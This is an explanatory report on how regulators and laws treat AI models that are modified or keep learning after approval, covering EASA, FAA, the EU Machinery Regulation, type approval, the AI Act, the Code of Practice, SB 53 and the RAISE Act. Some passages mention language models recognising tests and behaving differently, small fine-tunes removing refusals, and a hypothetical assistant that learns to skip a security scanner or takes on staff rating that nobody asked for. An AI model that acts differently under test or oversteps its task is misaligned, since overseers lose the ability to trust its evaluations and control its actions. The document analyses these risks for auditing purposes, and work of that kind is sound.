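A developer can release a new version of a frozen model but has to show what the change affects, whether it changes the weights or the computer that runs them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that a developer who moves an approved model to a different processor or software platform has to analyse which parts of the assurance case to redo, and that the earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over. Anthropic's compiler bug is a good argument for that rule, because it corrupted answers while the weights stayed the same.

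The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addresses learning in service more directly. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned AI", which is static, from "learning AI", which adapts in its operating environment, and calls for different assurance methods for each. According to an excerpt in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile. Urban Air Mobility News quotes another passage, which says developers can assure learned AI during design and validation. The first approvals will be for models that nobody updates after deployment.

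The roadmap's definition depends on whether the designer directly controls the algorithm, and doesn't mention weights. By that test, a coding assistant with fixed weights and a growing memory would probably count as learning AI, because its behaviour adapts to where it is used. An auditor who checked only whether the weights had changed would misclassify it.

### New aviation texts and what they leave out

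Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In slides on a draft from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies responsible, limit the first issue to "non-adaptive" machine learning that uses labelled examples, which excludes learning in operation. For aircraft, the first issue goes no higher than level C. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, still expected it to be published during 2026.

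EASA's own rules are moving faster than the standard. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on November 10, 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet requirements it must apply under the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers both supervised learning (from labelled data) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

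On June 3, 2026, the agency released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which it says adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention learning in operation, so it doesn't establish that aircraft may learn in flight. A model trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to keep learning once it is in use. A developer can do all the trial and error in a simulator, then freeze the model and install it. Cursor's Composer, for instance, is trained by reinforcement learning, but each released version has fixed weights until the next one replaces it.

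The joint standard is further behind on reinforcement learning. EUROCAE aims to publish a report on the technique, with a gap analysis, in June 2027.

EASA expects operators to monitor a model after approval. Its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities suggests asking applicants how they will detect degraded performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour (EASA, 2026). Under this kind of monitoring, change is a problem to detect and manage. But a system that keeps learning is supposed to change, so its auditor has to tell good changes from bad ones.

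The regulators also disagree over what counts as evidence, and the disagreement matters more for learners than for frozen models. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises how developers build a model over how the finished model performs. The FAA wants measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For a learner, those measurements go out of date at the next update. Evidence about the learning process could in principle last longer, since the same update rule produces every later version. But EASA's process also requires developers to check the training data, and nobody can check experience that an instance hasn't had yet. Simulated histories could fill part of this gap, though no aviation text described here accepts them as a substitute.

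The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on what evidence of a frozen neural network's safety would satisfy existing regulations. The small network replaces a slow conventional algorithm and recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, because the pilot makes the decision and a poor recommendation does limited harm. Before the agreement, the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, its training data and its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network got no easier treatment for being a small part of a larger system.

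A similar trial with a system that keeps learning would have to start somewhere even less risky. The FAA sees experimental aircraft and small drones as good places to gain experience with AI, and they would also suit AI that keeps learning. An operator could let a few drones adapt over an empty field and compare them with drones whose AI stays fixed, without first having to show that an airliner could carry the same system.

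### Aircraft that adapted in flight

Aircraft had adaptive controls long before modern machine learning. The third X-15, a rocket plane from a joint NASA and US military research programme, had a control system called the MH-96. The aircraft flew from thick air into near-vacuum and back, so a fixed setting that worked at one height would be too weak or too strong at another. The MH-96 adjusted its own gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move in response to an error. It raised the gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held it near that point.

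On November 15, 1967, the aircraft went into a spin at high altitude. After the aircraft came out of the spin, its control system began a violent pitching oscillation and didn't reduce its gain enough to stop it. The aircraft broke up, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Other causes included an electrical fault and Adams's loss of orientation.

The aircraft had completed 64 flights before that one. Even if those flights had all been independent and typical, the zero-failure bound would only have put the chance of losing the aircraft below about 5% per flight. They also gave little evidence about how the system would adapt during recovery from a spin. The MH-96 was a very simple learner. It adjusted a few gains by a rule its designers understood, and it kept no lasting memory of its experience.

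In the 2000s NASA tried neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter. The network added corrections to a conventional controller to help keep the aircraft controllable after damage. To test this, engineers made one tail surface behave as if it had jammed, and pilots flew in formation with the adaptation on and off. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the response in pitch but also created a tendency to oscillate in roll as the pilot and the aircraft reacted to each other.

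The adaptation achieved its purpose but caused a new problem in a neighbouring task, much as retraining a coding assistant on accepted code can weaken its refusals. An auditor who tested only pitch would have favoured the network and missed the problem. The engineers also had a conventional controller to fall back on, whereas most AI products have no equivalent.

### Machinery with self-evolving behaviour

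The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is unusual in having a category for products that change themselves. It covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. The corrected text applies from January 20, 2027, replacing a 2006 directive.

Manufacturers can assess much ordinary machinery themselves, but for self-evolving safety systems they have to involve a notified body. The notified body can examine a type, after which the manufacturer checks that its production matches. Alternatively, it can approve and supervise the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine a single machine. Examining a type fits identical copies best. Supervising the quality system seems to suit a system that keeps learning better, because the notified body can look at how the manufacturer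 controls learning as well as at the state of one sample.

The Regulation also limits what the machine may learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions and include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

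A factory robot that stops when someone comes near might take half a second to do so. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 centimetres in that time, so the robot has to react while the person is further away than that. The robot may learn a quicker path between two conveyor belts, but it must not learn that workers usually turn aside at the last moment and so wait until they are 50 centimetres away. The manufacturer could enforce this with a fixed distance limit that the learning software can't alter, and the notified body could examine that limit once.

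This is a sensible way to certify a system that learns, but it depends on a limit that a simple device can measure. For example, a sensor can measure the distance to a worker, but no equally simple device can measure whether code is secure.

Under the Regulation, a modification made after sale is "substantial" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk to the point where the machine needs new protective measures. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. That works when a factory rebuilds its robot, but it's less clear who made the modification when the robot taught itself. The manufacturer designed the update rule, but the robot learned from its experience in the factory. The manufacturer could argue that it could not have foreseen the conditions there, and the factory could reply that it only used the robot as intended.

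The record-keeping rules might help settle such a dispute if the investigation starts early enough. Logs of uploaded safety software versions must cover five years, but data on the safety system's decisions need only be kept for one year after collection. An investigator who arrived after 18 months might know which software the robot started with but have no record of the decisions that showed how it had changed.

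The meaning of "self-evolving" is also open to argument. It clearly covers a system that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a camera system that learned to recognise people during development and then had its weights frozen. If it does, many fixed models would have to go to a notified body. An auditor should ask the manufacturer which reading it used and why.

### Type approval as a model for copies

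Of the older forms of assurance, type approval best fits a frozen AI model. Before a new car goes on sale in the EU, an authority approves the type based on tests of representative vehicles. The manufacturer then certifies that each car matches the type, and the authority checks that production stays consistent. Physical copies vary because tools wear out and suppliers change, so somebody has to keep sampling them. Software copies don't vary in this way, so an auditor can use a hash to check every copy.

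UN Regulation 156 covers the software updates that cars now receive after sale. A manufacturer needs an approved process for managing updates and has to assess whether each one affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer may need to extend the approval. An identification number links the approved systems to their software. Under a similar rule, every change to the coding assistant's weights, system prompt or inference software would need a recorded decision about whether the old audit still applies.

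A product that behaves differently during testing can defeat type approval, and the same weakness applies to AI. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Production checks wouldn't have caught this, since every car matched the approved type. Language models can often recognise tests too, without anyone programming them to. An auditor of copies therefore needs evidence from ordinary use, just as regulators needed to measure exhaust on real roads.

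The comparison with cars also makes failures look more manageable than they are. Cars of the same type share design faults, but they wear out at different times and their drivers notice problems gradually, which often leaves time for a recall. A million copies of a model can receive the same new trigger on the same morning, although a rollback can be much faster than a recall.

Type approval fails for instances that keep learning, because each instance begins to differ from the approved type as soon as it learns something. An authority could define the type broadly, as the base model with its update rule and everything they might produce. But then every instance would conform to the type, and users could no longer tell from conformity whether a particular instance was safe.

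### Periodic examination as a model for learners

People keep learning after they qualify, so some professions check them again. A private pilot in the United States needs a flight review every 24 months, and airline captains have checks much more often. Doctors in the United Kingdom usually go through revalidation every five years, which draws on annual appraisals, feedback from colleagues and patients, and any complaints. Doctors may change after they graduate, but they must stay above a standard to keep their licence.

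Licensing each learning system the way people are licensed would require a large number of tests. If an auditor gave each of a million coding assistants 300 tests twice a year, it would run about 1.6 million tests a day, equal to 16% of the assistants' normal traffic of 10 million requests. With 3,000 tests each time, the tests would outnumber the real requests. Long intervals between tests also suit people better than assistants, because most people's skills change slowly, while an assistant can acquire a new habit in an afternoon.

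A more serious problem is that an examiner can infer less from a short test of an AI model than from a short test of a person. A flight review may last only a couple of hours, but the examiner can learn a good deal from it because human abilities tend to go together and experienced instructors know how pilots usually go wrong. A language model can solve a hard problem and fail an easy one that resembles it. The FAA similarly advises treating AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human. Even when AI automates something a person could do, it operates and malfunctions in notably different ways, so a pilot who expects human mistakes will be watching for the wrong ones.

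Licensing also relies on the licence holder being accountable. A pilot loses her living if she loses her licence, so she has a reason to practise, report problems and refuse to fly when she is ill. The FAA holds that AI can't be accountable, and that its designers and maintainers are, unless the law assigns responsibility to someone else. Suspending a coding assistant's licence would therefore achieve little unless the penalty fell on the company that ran it.

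A licence also covers only one person, whereas AI instances that keep learning share a base model and an update rule. If 50 assistants out of a million fail the same test, the cause may already be present in all of them, including those not due for examination until later, while an examiner who sees 50 pilots fail the same exercise in a week may suspect a single flying school. The operator therefore has to be able to pause learning in every instance based on a few results.

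An auditor of AI can do some things that no flight examiner can, such as run hundreds of dangerous scenarios on a disposable copy of the instance. If the instance fails, the operator can restore the snapshot that passed the last audit and replay the instance's later experience in stages to find where it went wrong.

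## How AI laws and frontier-model rules treat changed models

Most of the rules that apply to a coding assistant come from general AI laws, because it isn't an aircraft or a medical device. These laws must define when a changed model counts as a new one, because a new model may need another assessment. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products, and for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can go into many products. It sets conditions for high-risk systems that keep learning. When a customer modifies a general-purpose model, EU regulators usually treat the result as a new model only if the customer did a huge amount of training.

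### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements that include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. After a substantial modification, the system counts as new and needs another assessment.

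*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains how Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. A change after release is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. CERRE lists new tools, revised system prompts and reconfigured filters among the changes that might count, so a growing memory could count too, even if the weights are frozen.

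In one of the paper's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its staff then use the system to consider employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and add a tool that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Either change could affect who gets rejected, but the Act has no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. Companies discussing the problem in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* call the definition vague.

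Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system, so in the clear case the retailer would need to arrange the new assessment. The retailer could reuse old tests for anything the change didn't affect. This helps if the change is a separate video tool, but much less if it is retraining, because retraining can alter behaviour that seems unrelated to the new data.

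### Learning within limits set in advance

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system and its performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time. This resembles the change control plans for American medical devices.

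Because the exception refers to performance as well as to the system, describing only the update rule is probably not enough. "The assistant will learn from recruiters' decisions" doesn't specify how the assistant may change. A provider could instead promise, with support from simulated histories, that every instance will find at least 80% of strong applicants and that the rates for men and women will differ by no more than five percentage points. An instance that later finds 85% of the strong men and 75% of the strong women exceeds the five-point limit, even though its average is still 80%.

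*Article 43.4* (myctrl.tools) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current customer keeps using the system. If learning takes one instance outside the limits, that instance could therefore need its own assessment while thousands of others don't.

For most uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself and can therefore choose the limits. CERRE points out that a broad initial assessment makes later reassessment less likely. An auditor should compare the declared limits with the range of learned states and the length of learning that the provider tested.

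A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it as planned, which slightly changes what the scores mean. Although nobody has changed the alarm system, it may now miss patients it would have caught before.

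Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. Suppose a hiring assistant shortlists 60 men and 40 women from equally good groups of the same size, and the company hires a tenth of each, six men and four women. If the assistant then learns from those hires, its earlier bias becomes part of its training data. An auditor can look for this by training one copy on those hires and another on applicants whom people selected without the assistant, then comparing the copies' shortlists.

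### What the 2026 amendments changed

These high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The recitals describe changes to Article 43(3) but none to the rule for systems that continue to learn.

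The amendments also moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by August 2028.

A grace period in Article 111(2) may matter more than the delay for systems that keep learning. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This is reasonable for identical copies, but a provider could sell one hiring assistant in November 2027 and 100,000 more in 2028, each of which then learns something different. The provider could argue that the design consists of the released model and the update rule, and that neither has changed. If regulators accepted this, those assistants might never undergo the assessment that requires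 the provider to set limits on their learning. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

### When a customer becomes the provider of a model

The duties for general-purpose models are already in force, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. How they apply to a changed model depends on who changed it.

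When the original provider changes a model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the result as the same model. Everything the provider does to the model after the main training run starts, whether before or after release, is part of one lifecycle. If Composer's developer counts as its provider, 1,750 versions a year would legally be one model. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess that risk throughout the lifecycle.

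A person or company that changes another provider's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the European Commission uses training compute, the number of calculations done in training. The modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

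The guidelines justify this on the grounds that so much extra training is expected to change a model significantly. That seems right, but a model can also change significantly with very little training. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, as few as 100 harmless examples ruined a Llama 3.1 model's refusals. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Meta trained the version with 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. One pass through 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or one hundred-millionth of the threshold.

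A regulator could still argue that such a change is significant, since the one-third figure is only an indicator. But the FAQ presents the figure as the condition and says that most fine-tuning won't make a developer a provider. Neither document is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models, including notifying the European Commission.

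When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, it may be unclear who modified it. A footnote in the guidelines lists control of the weights as an important factor, which suggests that the original provider could be responsible, because it keeps the weights. The duty would then fall on the company best able to test the modified model.

### When the Code of Practice requires a new safety report

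Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company that signs the code's safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined, for example by further training that changes the model's capabilities or propensities, access to new tools, a serious incident or a material change in how people use the model.

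If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, except in cases such as when a model's capabilities and propensities haven't changed or a more capable replacement is less than a month away.

The six-month rule can catch gradual drift, in which no single update seems material but hundreds of them together are. Article 43(4) has no such periodic check. CERRE suggests adding one for high-risk systems, to decide whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. CERRE otherwise favors exempting routine updates from reassessment, and Apple and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series. Its support for a periodic check therefore deserves more weight than its concerns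 about compliance costs.

The Code is better suited to changes that a company makes than to changes that users cause. If an instance gradually learns to give way to objections, the change isn't obviously "deliberate", so the duty to assess before release may not apply. In that case, the company has a "reasonable" time to update its report after becoming aware of the grounds for doing so. The Code still requires the company to monitor the model and run lighter tests at suitable points, which the company can define by time, training compute or user access, among other things. An auditor should ask whether any of those tests use instances that have been learning for months.

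### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

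The law doesn't define "substantially modified". These large developers must publish a safety framework, which must include how they decide when a modification requires a new report. A company could set a high threshold, but it faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its own framework. An auditor can therefore compare a changed model with the company's published criteria. Customers who add a small fine-tune aren't covered, because they have used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations themselves.

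New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which could reveal a dangerous learned change after it causes harm. The agreed version largely follows SB 53, so it is likely to create the same uncertainty about what counts as a substantial modification.

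### How developers decide to test again

The developer policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* all use capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and commit the companies to testing whether their models are approaching those thresholds.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in what prompts a new test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to any update that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. It also applies to some changes in deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more mechanical, calling for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic has since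 reorganised the policy around periodic risk reports, so an auditor needs the version that was in force when the model changed.

Neither approach would do much about a bank's assistant that has learned to skip a security scanner. The assistant has become more careless without becoming more capable, so a capability test could give the same result as before.

Fine-tuning a model in a company's safety tests does not necessarily show what happens when customers fine-tune it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how developers draw out the full abilities of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and notes that the EU's Code lists fine-tuning as one possible method. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weights model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. This helps to estimate what a skilled attacker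 could achieve, but not how often a bank's harmless fine-tuning will weaken the model's refusals.

Readers of a system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model, can check whether it reports tests with months of accumulated memory and tests of models made through the developer's fine-tuning service. If it reports neither, its results apply to the released model with an empty memory.

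### One case: a million small changes

Suppose a company trains a coding model with 100 billion weights, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It sells a million assistants, each of which updates its own weights on 20 million tokens of its user's work. That takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per assistant. The threshold for becoming a provider is 10²⁵ operations, more than 800,000 times as much.

| Rule | Effect of one user's change | Who has duties |
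|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | None, because ordinary coding isn't a high-risk use | Nobody, unless someone gives the assistant a high-risk purpose |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Far below the one-third threshold | The original provider |
| Code of Practice | New report only if the change materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | The original provider, if it signed |
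| SB 53 | New report only if the version counts as "substantially modified" | The developer, if its training passes 10²⁶ operations |

The million changes together take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40% of the original training compute. That is above the one-third threshold, but the threshold applies to each modifier's change separately.

This matters less if the company runs the learning on its own servers, because it then controls the weights and regulators could treat all million versions as one model at different points in its lifecycle. The company would have to keep assessing systemic risk. Doing that properly would be hard without testing a sample of the changed assistants, but no rule sets the size of the sample.

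The clearest gap in the rules for general-purpose models arises when users download a model and it learns on their own computers. Each user is a separate modifier far below the threshold, so none of them becomes a provider, and the original company may have no access to the changed models.

If a manager uses one of the assistants to rank programmers for promotion, the company that employs the manager may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the assistant a new purpose. CERRE doubts that this rule works for agents that take up a high-risk task by themselves. For example, an assistant might learn which programmers write the most bugs and start including ratings in its weekly summary, even though nobody decided to use it for that. There would also be no initial assessment to compare it with, because nobody assessed it for evaluating staff.

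Suppose a vendor has sold 20,000 hiring assistants, and learning takes 1% of them outside the limits the vendor declared. Each of those 200 could need a new assessment. If the vendor's update rule caused the change, the vendor seems the natural party to do the assessment. If a customer fed its assistant a kind of data that the vendor hadn't planned for, the customer may have become the provider. The vendor might never find out, because the Act doesn't appear to require the customer to notify it. Once a customer becomes the provider, the vendor generally has to supply information and technical access, and the 2026 amendments added fines for vendors that don't.

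### Does learning by each user defeat these rules?

Wilf-Townsend argued in December 2025 that continual learning could be "the nail in the coffin" for regulation aimed at models. Laws such as the AI Act and SB 53 use training compute to identify the models worth regulating. If a model can gain abilities while in use, the compute used to train it before release becomes a worse guide to what it can do.

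Rules aimed at companies have a related weakness, because they govern how a developer trains, tests and releases its models, and some important changes to a model that keeps learning would happen after release. Developers currently understand their models best and control what they become. Learning in use would give some of that control to people who know much less about the models.

Article 43(4) is a partial answer to the first argument. It regulates the range of changes a system may go through, so it can cover a million different instances without treating each as a new product. But like the American plans for medical devices, it works only if the provider can describe acceptable results in advance, which is much easier for a hiring system than for a general assistant. Outside high-risk uses, providers don't have to set such limits. The one-third threshold supports Wilf-Townsend more directly,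 because it measures the amount of training and can miss a small change that removes a safeguard.

His argument about companies is much stronger for models that learn on users' own machines than for instances the companies host, because a company that runs the update rule can still test, pause or undo what each instance learns.

### Who should be liable

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the liability problem with an insurance tool. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A software company then retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and may have had no way to detect it. The developer could have tested for it but no longer controlled the model. The software company knew the particular risks of insurance.

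The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer that still controls the software can't escape liability just because the defect appeared after sale. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination alone isn't enough for a claim, so the insurer's clients would have to rely on other laws.

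The case is easier when a user deliberately trains a model to break the law. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding that user responsible, but liability won't deter people who are hard to catch or have no money to pay.

### The options and their costs

Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for several kinds of regulation. Continuous monitoring could detect dangerous new abilities in individual instances, but it could also mean watching what people do with their assistants. Regulators could place more duties on intermediaries and users, but many intermediaries and users couldn't test a model properly, and the risk of liability might deter them from using one that learns.

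Regulators could also control how developers allow models to change. This would put the duty on the people who design the update rule and require less surveillance of users, but it would forbid some useful learning along with the harmful kind. It also depends on whether developers can permit certain changes and block others, which Wilf-Townsend leaves as an open question. A developer can at least measure whether an instance of a hiring assistant has stayed within its limits, but for a general assistant, someone would first have to decide what the limits are.
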